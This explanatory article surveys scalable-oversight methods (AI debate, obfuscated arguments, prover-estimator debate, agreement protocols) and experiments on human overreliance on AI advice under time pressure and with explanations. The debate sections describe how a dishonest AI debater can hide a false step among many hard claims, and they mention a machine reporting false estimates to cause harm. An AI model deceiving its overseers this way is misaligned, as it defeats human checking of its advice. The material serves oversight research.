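The prover may need an impractical amount of computing to answer the questions. Researchers have developed "doubly efficient" proofs to limit the work on both sides. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends them to computations that consult an outside source of answers, which could be a person. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), one such method works if a small share of wrong answers from the source would not change the result, or if the answers have a simple algebraic structure. Human judgements have little such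 structure, so advice that depends on them would have to meet the first condition.

### Two advisers and a judge

A second machine could do the questioning instead of the person. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two machines answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which machine gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

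One example is a dispute about how many prime numbers a range contains. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. She must split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob then picks the half whose count he says is wrong.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
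| 33–64 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 57 |

The judge checks that Alice's counts add up in each row, and then only has to decide whether 57 is prime. It isn't, because 57 = 3 × 19, so Bob wins. Six splits are enough to narrow 64 numbers down to one, and 30 are enough for a billion. If Alice had been honest and Bob had objected anyway, the debate would have ended at a number she was right about.

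Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debates of this general kind let a judge with limited time settle any problem in PSPACE. They call this an analogy, because people are not algorithms and real machines do not play perfectly. In a small experiment where a program judged handwritten digits from six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. How well people judge debates has to be tested separately.

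A deadline can distort a debate by giving the last speaker an advantage. In another example from "AI Safety via Debate", Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge would probably pick Bali if the debate stopped after two statements, Alaska after three, and Bali again after four. The debate is supposed to continue until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, but a deadline may end it sooner.

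Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train machines. If training has taught a machine to give answers that would survive a debate, it can answer at the deadline without holding one. That saves the user time, but the user must then rely on the training having worked.

### When nobody can find the false step

Bob could find Alice's false count because he could count the primes himself. But in 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described what is now known as the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into so many difficult steps that an honest opponent can't find the false step, even if both know there is one.

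Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes of similar size. Bob can use quick tests to find out that the number is not prime, but they do not reveal its factors, and there is no publicly known way to find them in a practical time. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob knows this but can't tell which one, and Alice may not know either. If Bob picks a claim at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false one.

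In this case the judge could run the quick test and ignore the ranges. An argument about a bridge or a drug may have no such test. The judge can't reject every argument with steps that nobody can fault, because good arguments have such steps too. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that obfuscation arose naturally in earlier experiments, so it may not have to be deliberate.

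*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by giving up repeated splitting. The debaters must write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge, and the honest side can then win with limited computing. In the example, Alice would have to write out about 10³⁰⁰ divisions, so her trick would fail. But an honest debater also fails if the full argument is too long to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, for a large change to a program, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

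In their own method, prover-estimator debate, Alice still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither of them can find the false step, Bob still wins, because Alice can't show that he has misjudged any particular claim.

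Suppose Bob gives each of Alice's 1,000 ranges a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no factor. If the ranges were independent, the chance that none of them contained a factor would be only about 37 per cent. Alice can't point to any of Bob's estimates as clearly wrong, so she has not established her conclusion.

An honest Alice can lose through the same arithmetic. If her argument needs all 1,000 steps and all of them are true, Bob can still make it look doubtful by giving each step 99.9 per cent instead of 100, and no single estimate is wrong enough to be worth disputing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest debater can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. For example, if a program is backed by 1,000 tests and any 900 of them would be convincing, the argument for it is stable. They also assume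 that the problem splits into parts the debater can solve, and that these parts eventually lead to questions people can judge for themselves.

An early version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the mistake. In the corrected version, a false argument still loses on average when stability fails, but a true one may lose too. The researchers say that stability is therefore necessary for usefulness but not for safety. In an emergency, usefulness and safety are harder to separate, because rejecting good advice can also lead to deaths.

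### Agreeing without an explanation

A person and a machine can also compare estimates without arguing about the reasons. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two honest, perfectly rational people start from the same assumptions and their estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows, and so on. Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that such people need to exchange only about 1/*e*² bits, up to a constant factor, to very probably bring their estimates of a probability within *e* of each other. For *e* = 0.1 that is roughly 100 bits, less than a short sentence of text. The figure does not depend on how much either of them knows, so a machine could convey the effect of a million documents on its estimate without sending any of them.

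Working out what to say can take far longer than saying it. Aaronson's procedure for people with limited computing power takes time that grows exponentially with 1/*e*⁶, which is a million when *e* is 0.1. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth obtained similar results from weaker and more practical assumptions. Each side's estimates must be right on average in certain respects over many cases, but neither side has to be perfectly rational. Being right on average is less help in a single emergency. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Nayebi proved that when people and machines must agree on many goals, or when many parties must agree, no amount of computing power removes the burden of communication.

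Agreement also doesn't verify an answer, because two honest advisers who share a false assumption can agree on a wrong one. The theorems don't protect an officer from a machine that reports false estimates in order to run the ship aground.

### An adviser that is never wrong

People would have less need to check a machine that never gave a false answer. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved a limit on such machines, using these definitions:

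- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may decline to answer.
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

No system can meet all three. Suppose a system judges whether computer programs always stop, and someone writes a program that runs the system on its own code. The program runs forever if the system answers that it stops, and stops at once if the system gives any other response, including declining to answer. Either a "yes" or a "no" would be false, so an accurate system has to decline, and the program stops. Anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can use this argument to prove that the program stops, and so solve a problem that the system can't.

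This simple version assumes that the system always finishes its own work, but the full proof does not need this assumption. Another version covers systems that give probabilities, provided they always finish and are never off by more than 25 percentage points. Any such system must decline to answer for at least one program that stops with at least 99 per cent probability.

The definitions are strict. One error in a billion answers makes a system inaccurate, and one unsolved problem puts it below human level. The person's proof also depends on trusting that the system is accurate, and it fails if the system is not. Panigrahy and Sharan say that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and they don't claim that people reason better than machines. People run into similar problems, since nobody can truthfully answer yes or no to "Will you answer no?"

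The theorem rules out a promise that a machine will never be wrong and will also solve every problem that people can. It does not apply to the officer's machine, which is wrong in 5 per cent of passages. In related work on consistent reasoning, Bastounis and colleagues show that an AI that is never wrong, and that copes with different wordings of the same problem, must sometimes answer "I don't know". They also show that for some correct answers, no AI can give a logically correct explanation. "I don't know" is better than a confident mistake, but near a deadline it returns the decision to a person who now has less time.

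### Decisions that resist checking

If the officer's machine recommends port, a formal proof can show that the route stays over water charted at ten metres or more, but the ship may still run aground if the sand has moved since the survey. Irving and colleagues note that two machines cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. Debate could narrow the dispute about the route to one sandbank, but somebody would still have to measure the depth there. Facts about the future are even harder to check. For example, a doctor cannot check today how a patient will respond to a drug next month.

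Other decisions have no exact definition of a right answer. Suppose a town must either build a flood wall or move 200 families. People can check whether each plan fits the budget, but they have no comparable test for whether it is fair to the families. If the council defined fairness as equal compensation for every household, a program could check that instantly, but a plan could pass and still treat tenants or elderly residents badly. Similarly, Wiener's war machine, which learns from games, could meet its definition of victory and still produce a bad outcome.

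When only seconds remain, even a well-defined check may take too long. A judge who spent ten seconds on each of the 30 splits in a debate about a billion numbers would need five minutes. An officer with ten seconds may have time to check only one instrument, so the officer should know before the voyage which reading would be a reason to reject the machine's advice.

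## Experiments with AI advice under time pressure

A ship's officer who knows which instrument to check may still not check it when the ship is close to a shoal. Researchers study how people use advice under time pressure by giving them a task and an automated adviser, varying the time allowed, and recording how far they follow the advice. The results depend partly on how the researchers define following the advice.

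### Measuring reliance

In most of these experiments a person makes a first judgement alone, sees the advice, and then makes a final judgement. When the judgement is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor first estimates that 40 per cent of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. An AI's estimate is 60 per cent, and the doctor then changes the estimate to 50. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.5. Staying at 40 would give 0, and adopting the AI's figure would give 1.

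If the AI had also said 40, the formula would divide by zero. A doctor who overshot to 70 would score 1.5, and one who moved away from the advice to 30 would score −0.5. Some researchers therefore use a normalised version that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance from the first estimate to the final one by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the advice. The doctor who settles on 50 still scores 0.5. But the doctor who moves away to 30 scores 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 0.25, the same as one who moves a quarter of the way towards the advice.

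*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that people typically move their estimates about 30 per cent of the way towards outside advice. Moving about half of the way would generally be rational if the advice is well meant and independent of the first estimate, but only when the person and the adviser are about equally accurate. A more accurate adviser deserves more weight.

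A weight of advice does not show whether the advice was right. For choices between options, researchers can count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. These counts can mislead too. Suppose an adviser is wrong in ten cases. A person had already made the same mistake in six of them, and the advice changes the person's mind in one of the other four. The person then agrees with wrong advice in seven of the ten cases, although the advice did harm in only one.

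Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. About half used a stricter pair of measures, which leave out cases where the person and the adviser agreed from the start. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch to right advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first resist wrong advice, which was three out of four times in the example. Higher scores are better on both measures.

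### Medicines for aliens

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to prescribe medicines for sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. One rule might be that brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and another that low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating should be treated with tranquillisers. The best medicine scored 1, a medicine that fitted fewer of the symptoms scored 0.5, and any other scored 0.

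The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, so a participant who always followed it would have scored 0.70 on average. It also gave a short reason, such as "low blood pressure", which participants could check against the rules. One group had no AI. Another saw the advice together with the puzzle, and a third saw it only after making a first decision. The arrangement varied at random from puzzle to puzzle for a fourth group. To create time pressure, a clock counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. Participants could overrun, but the clock then turned red and continued into negative numbers.

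In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the clock on screen in every other shift. Swaroop and colleagues counted an answer as overreliance if it matched a wrong or second-best recommendation. Among people who saw the advice first, overreliance rose from 51 per cent without the clock to 56 per cent with it, a difference that chance could explain.

The comparison between timed and untimed shifts was weak because the effect of the clock lasted. People who started without it worked faster after a timed shift, even with the clock gone, so their later untimed shifts looked much like their timed ones. If the same thing happens at work, people who learn to take advice quickly in a crisis may keep doing so when they have time to think, although this experiment followed participants for only 20 minutes.

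In a second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with the clock throughout or without it.

| Group | Average score, without → with clock | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after a first decision | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

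This time, overreliance clearly rose among people who saw the advice first. But they lost only 0.03 points per alien while almost halving their time, whereas people without an AI lost 0.15. Under time pressure, people who had to decide before seeing the advice overrelied less than those who saw it first, but took 14 seconds longer per alien.

Some people overrelied on the AI throughout. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into a half that overrelied more and a half that overrelied less, and found that how people behaved in the first ten minutes predicted which half they would be in during the second ten. The half that overrelied less scored higher than both people without an AI and the AI alone, while the other half did not outscore both. This is partly true by definition, since accepting wrong medicines lowers the score, but it largely held when the researchers sorted people by their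 first ten minutes and scored them on the second ten.

On hard puzzles under time pressure, people who overrelied more on the AI scored 55 per cent when the advice came first and 70 per cent when they had to decide before seeing it. People who overrelied less did about equally well either way, so for them deciding first mostly just took extra time. Personality questionnaires predicted little of this. An employer who wanted to require this step only of the people who benefit from it would probably have to watch how employees work with the AI first.

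### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Counting the cells would be more accurate, but it takes too long for routine work, so pathologists usually judge by eye. The experts first judged all the images without AI. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI's estimate on screen, along with pictures of the cells it had detected. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

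The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, but it still reduced the experts' average error. Without a countdown, their error fell from 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.7 with the AI. With the countdown, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2.

The researchers counted cases of automation bias using a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells, which one kind of genetic test requires. An estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true figure. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side, in line with a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to the correct side, in line with a correct AI estimate. At this threshold, experts who switched to agree with the AI went from right to wrong slightly more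 often than from wrong to right, even though the AI reduced the average error.

The 7 per cent is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it does not measure how often experts gave in when the AI was wrong. Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists differ a good deal on this task, and one who judges the same image again after two weeks may give an estimate on the other side of the threshold even without advice. A group that judged the images twice without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

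Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, with 19 in 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. The errors were larger with the countdown, on average 27.8 points from the true figure instead of 19.4. But there were so few errors, and they varied so widely, that a difference of this size could easily be chance.

There is better evidence that the experts relied on the AI more under time pressure. Their average reliance, on the normalised measure, rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the weight on the AI's figure also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the expert's own earlier figure fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less.

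Part of the rise in reliance may come from how reliance was measured. People are less consistent when they judge in a hurry, so their second estimate will tend to be further from their first whether or not they defer to the AI. The normalised measure counts any change between the two estimates as reliance, even a change away from the advice.

### When less time means less reliance

*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time people had to look at a problem before seeing the AI's advice from the time they had to make a final decision afterwards. Other experiments combine the two. People were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time for the final decision. The effect of the time before the advice depended on the task.

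In experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, by contrast, people relied less on the AI's prediction and more on their own knowledge when they had longer to decide. Their paper, *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), treats the AI's answer as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little.

These two results are compatible if time pressure makes people do whatever needs the least further thought. They would then accept advice that comes first, but keep an answer they had already committed to, because changing it means thinking again. Cao and colleagues did find that participants generally stuck to their first responses. The alien puzzles and the study of pathologists also fit this explanation reasonably well. In the puzzles, time pressure raised overreliance by 18 points when the advice came first and by only 8 when it came second. The pathologists had judged the images before, but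 that was two weeks earlier, and they had the AI's figure in front of them when they judged against the countdown.

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect luggage X-rays, with or without an automated aid. The shorter time made performance worse without the aid and when the aid's advice came before the person's own inspection, but not when the advice came afterwards. This makes the study hard to classify. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as a case of reduced reliance under time pressure, but if people had simply kept to their hurried first judgements, the shorter time should have made them do worse even when the advice came afterwards.

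The difference may arise because Rieger and Manzey shortened the time for inspection rather than the time for the final decision. A person who has had only 4.5 seconds to inspect a suitcase has good reason to doubt what they saw, and may still have time to accept the advice. Someone who has looked carefully but has only a moment to reconsider has less reason to doubt their own judgment and less time to change it. The effect of a deadline therefore probably depends on which period it shortens, although neither team varied both the shortened period and the order of the advice.

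Differences in the aids' reliability may explain some of the remaining conflict. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which operators had a highly reliable aid. When they had plenty of time, they tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure they tended to follow the recommendations, and did as well as the aid or better. But reliability can't explain all of the conflict, because Rieger and Manzey tested both a highly reliable aid and a poor one. In their experiments, people working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, and time pressure never improved overall performance.

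### Language models as advisers

More recent experiments use language models, which can explain their advice or hold a conversation about it. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People get about 55 per cent of such judgements right, little better than chance. Participants judged each review, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. Some saw the verdict alone, some also saw which words had influenced it, and some read an explanation written by ChatGPT. In the timed condition, a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus only if it came within 30 seconds.

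Among people who read ChatGPT's explanations, time pressure significantly lowered both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, meaning that they took up right advice less often and gave in to wrong advice more often. These results fit better with people becoming worse at telling good advice from bad than with people relying more on the AI, since greater reliance would have led them to take up more of the right advice too. Haduong and Smith suggest instead that stressed participants relied more on the AI, and one participant admitted to just going along with it in the timed cases.

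In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, whose hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

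In the first study, which did not vary the time allowed, people who consulted the chatbot followed it on 92.7 per cent of the puzzles where it was right and 79.8 per cent of those where it was wrong. A few seconds of arithmetic would have exposed the wrong answer to a puzzle like the bat and ball. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. These two figures average about 51 per cent, so people would do slightly better overall with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with none.

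A second study gave half of its 485 participants a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Shaw and Nave report that correct answers from the chatbot made up for some of the harm from time pressure, while wrong answers lowered accuracy with or without the limit.

In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied longer work, giving 40 freelance programmers either one hour or four to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. Software recorded what each programmer did, and a language model estimated how many steps a person would have needed without AI. The score is the share of those steps that the tools saved, so a programmer who took 150 steps instead of an estimated 250 would score 0.4. The average was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four. Programmers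 with one hour also reused the AI's output directly in about 26 per cent of their interactions with it, compared with 12 per cent for those with four hours.

This result is weaker support for an effect of time pressure than it looks. Padmakumar and colleagues took it as established that pressure raises reliance, and used the experiment to test whether their new score would detect the rise. Older measures, such as the share of code that came from the AI, showed no significant difference between the groups. The new score may well be more sensitive, but anyone who doubts that pressure raises reliance could equally take the disagreement as a reason to doubt the score. The score also does not distinguish good code from bad, so a programmer who gives a routine job to a reliable tool can score the same as one who copies in code with a security hole.

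### A mistake or a sensible response

Relying more on advice when time is short can be reasonable, because people's own judgement gets worse and a check may no longer be worth the delay. Swaroop and colleagues told participants to treat aliens accurately but also to treat as many as possible. At the average rates in the table, people who saw the advice first would earn about 12 points in 20 minutes without time pressure and about 22 with it, despite overrelying more. Measured by points, even the people under time pressure were too careful, since accepting every recommendation after five seconds would have earned about 168. If each wrong medicine had killed a patient, and the patients could safely have waited, the slower methods would have been better.

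The pathologists' extra reliance also looks sensible, because it is about what their own loss of accuracy would justify. If two estimates have independent errors and neither runs consistently high or low, the best weight to put on the advice is *p*² ÷ (*p*² + *a*²), where *p* is the person's typical error and *a* the adviser's. The pathologists' average error alone was 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. If the AI's error was about 14 points, the best weight rises from about 0.48 to 0.54, as the pathologists' reliance did. The 14 is an assumption that fits the 0.48, and the normalised measure of reliance is not quite the same as a weight.

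To tell a sensible response from a mistake, researchers need to know separately how people treat right advice and how they treat wrong advice. Suppose a person and an adviser choose differently between two options, so exactly one of them is right. The table compares someone who has plenty of time with two people under time pressure.

| Person | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct if adviser is right in 80% of disagreements | Correct if adviser is right in 50% |
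|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has plenty of time | 80% | 40% | 76% | 70% |
| Relies more under pressure | 90% | 60% | 80% | 65% |
| Judges advice less well under pressure | 70% | 60% | 64% | 55% |

Under time pressure, overreliance rises from 40 to 60 per cent for both people. The person who relies more on advice does better if the adviser is right in more than two-thirds of disagreements, but the person who judges advice less well does worse however often the adviser is right.

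Haduong and Smith measured both kinds of case, and their participants who read ChatGPT's explanations resemble the last row. Participants in the timed condition also took only about 20 seconds on average, so many of them could have thought for longer without losing the bonus. That is fairly good evidence of a mistake. But the AI's verdicts in this experiment were wrong half the time by design, which is no better than chance for a two-way choice, so relying on them more could not have helped.

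*Raising the Stakes* (2025) also separated cases with right advice from cases with wrong advice. People who took longer over a decision resisted more of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the right advice, which is the difference between the first two rows of the table. They had no deadline, however, and may have taken longer because they already doubted the advice. The pathologists moved less toward the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, but they still moved toward it.

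### Small stakes and solvable tasks

The stakes in these experiments were low. The best performer in each group of alien doctors won three dollars, and no patient's treatment depended on the pathologists' estimates. Low stakes might make people careless, in which case the experiments exaggerate overreliance. But *Raising the Stakes* found a tendency for people to defer to wrong advice more when the stakes were higher, so we can't assume that a real emergency would make them more careful.

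Most sessions were also short, and most participants were beginners. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used people with no special knowledge of the task. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) points out that emergency staff have training and experience in making dangerous decisions quickly, but are still open to bias. The countdown was artificial even for the pathologists, whose usual time pressure comes from the number of samples waiting. A half-hour session cannot show how people respond after a thousand correct recommendations, when they may have stopped checking them.

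With more time, participants could have understood most of the tasks and found the adviser's mistakes themselves. The rules for each alien were on the screen, a pathologist could have counted the cells, and anyone could have verified the answers to the puzzles. The hotel reviews are the main exception, because people judge them badly at any speed. But an extra ten minutes would not have let Berliner and Day work out the chess table's strategy. An experiment closer to their position would use advice that participants cannot understand however long they have, and would vary the time available for the few checks they can still make.

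## Experiments on whether explanations help

If people follow bad advice because they cannot see what is wrong with it, adding an explanation might help. To test this, researchers give some people a machine's advice alone and others the advice with reasons, then compare how well they decide. An explanation can improve decisions by helping people tell right advice from wrong. It can also simply lead them to follow the advice more often, which raises accuracy too if the machine is usually right.

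### The pooled results

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI's help. To put different tasks on one scale, they divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. On this scale, 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one.

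People working with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The shortfall came from tasks where the AI was stronger, where the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The combination beat both by 0.46 on tasks where people were stronger.

One team in the sample used the same set-up for several tasks. Its AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at classifying pictures of birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews. With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose from 81 to 90 per cent on birds. On reviews it rose from 55 to 69 per cent, still below the AI's 73. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, people will be worst at judging advice on the questions where they most need it.

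Explanations made no detectable difference to the shortfall, which was 0.25 with them and 0.21 without. But these figures mostly compare different experiments, and researchers may have added explanations to harder tasks. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) isolated the effect better by comparing people who had AI advice and an explanation with people who had AI advice alone. Among 7,706 participants, explanations raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Advice and explanation together raised accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

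Even the average effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag graded the studies for flaws, such as not reporting how people were assigned to groups. The effect was 0.28 in the studies with the most serious flaws and 0.05 in the soundest. Without the worst studies, the average was 0.07, which chance could explain.

Most of these explanations listed the factors that had influenced the AI or showed similar cases, unlike the fluent paragraphs that language models write. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with an AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with an AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

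This time, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone than those without. This is weak evidence that explanations help, because the comparison is again between different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better advice. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as a hypothesis.

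Another objection is that the experiments rarely gave people a chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the first analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. People given explanations without this feedback performed 0.31 below the better of human or AI alone, while those given both performed 0.30 above it. The second figure rests on only 24 results, and the true effect might be zero. No experiment had varied the feedback itself.

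The idea is still plausible, because someone who sees how cases turn out can learn which of a machine's reasons tend to accompany right answers. In an emergency, people see the outcome too late for it to help with the decision, so they would need to have practised with the same machine beforehand.

### Explanations written by language models

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from a short profile whether a student would pass a course, or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of them got no explanation. The others also read an explanation that the researchers had told the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

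The four groups did not differ detectably in accuracy. But people followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The increase was smaller with persuasive explanations and tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because the exaggerated language put readers off. People also followed wrong predictions more often, and that increase was at least as large as the one for correct predictions.

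These participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they had the combination of explanations and feedback that looked promising in the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues. The combination didn't help them, though 20 decisions may be too few to learn how a model behaves.

People took longest to decide after an extremely persuasive explanation. The measured times understate the delay from all three kinds of explanation, because timing started only once the full text had appeared. Words appeared one at a time, about a sixteenth of a second apart on average, so a 100-word explanation would have added about six unmeasured seconds.

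In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did count the reading time. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 gave a verdict, either alone or with a written reason. The researchers arranged for the verdict to be right in 16 of every 20 cases. The table shows how the results changed when the verdict came with a reason.

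| Group | Correct | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 70% → 73% | 66% → 75% | 5.9 → 10.3 |
| Recruited online | 74% → 75% | 76% → 80% | 6.9 → 11.9 |

The gain in accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in overreliance probably isn't. The AI did not cause all the errors counted as overreliance, since people working without it got a little over half of the same cases wrong. People took about 75 per cent longer on each case when they read the reasons. Both groups would have scored 80 per cent by accepting every AI verdict.

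Newer models do not seem to change the pattern much. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was correct in three cases out of four. Explanations raised accuracy from about 62 to 65 per cent, a statistically significant gain. People who read them followed correct advice 74.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.9 per cent without explanations. They also rejected wrong advice slightly less often, 37.7 per cent of the time compared with 40.0, though that drop could be due to chance.

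The explanations helped because the advice was mostly right, and there is no sign that readers became better at finding the errors. If people changed their behaviour in the same way with an adviser that was right only one time in four, their accuracy would fall by about half a point. A participant who accepted all the advice would have scored 75 per cent, which suggests that people would have gained more from knowing how often the machine was right than from reading its reasons.

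Half of the participants in this experiment also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was equally accurate whether or not the two verdicts agreed. People still followed the advice more when they saw the verdicts agree, and seeing them disagree did not make people more careful. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) similarly found that agreement among several AI advisers, each with its own written explanation, led to overreliance. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform.

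The most favorable result for explanations comes from medicine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases with scans to diagnose. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct the model's mistakes.

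Their figures for the mistakes do not support this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30 per cent of the time with the reasoning, and between 25 and 31 per cent of the time without it. They accepted right diagnoses more often with the reasoning, in 91 to 94 per cent of cases compared with 81 to 90 per cent without it. The model was also right more often when it wrote out its steps, in 80 per cent of cases instead of 75, so this group received better advice. The gain remained significant after one statistical correction for that difference, but not when the researchers kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format.

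Another group received five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the model's top choice was wrong, these radiologists still followed it 63 to 80 per cent of the time. The form of an explanation can evidently do harm, even for specialists with an average of nearly 14 years in medicine. Participants had no time limit, but the step-by-step text averaged 189 words and the bare version 63, a difference of about half a minute's reading at 240 words a minute.

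### Doctors choosing a dose

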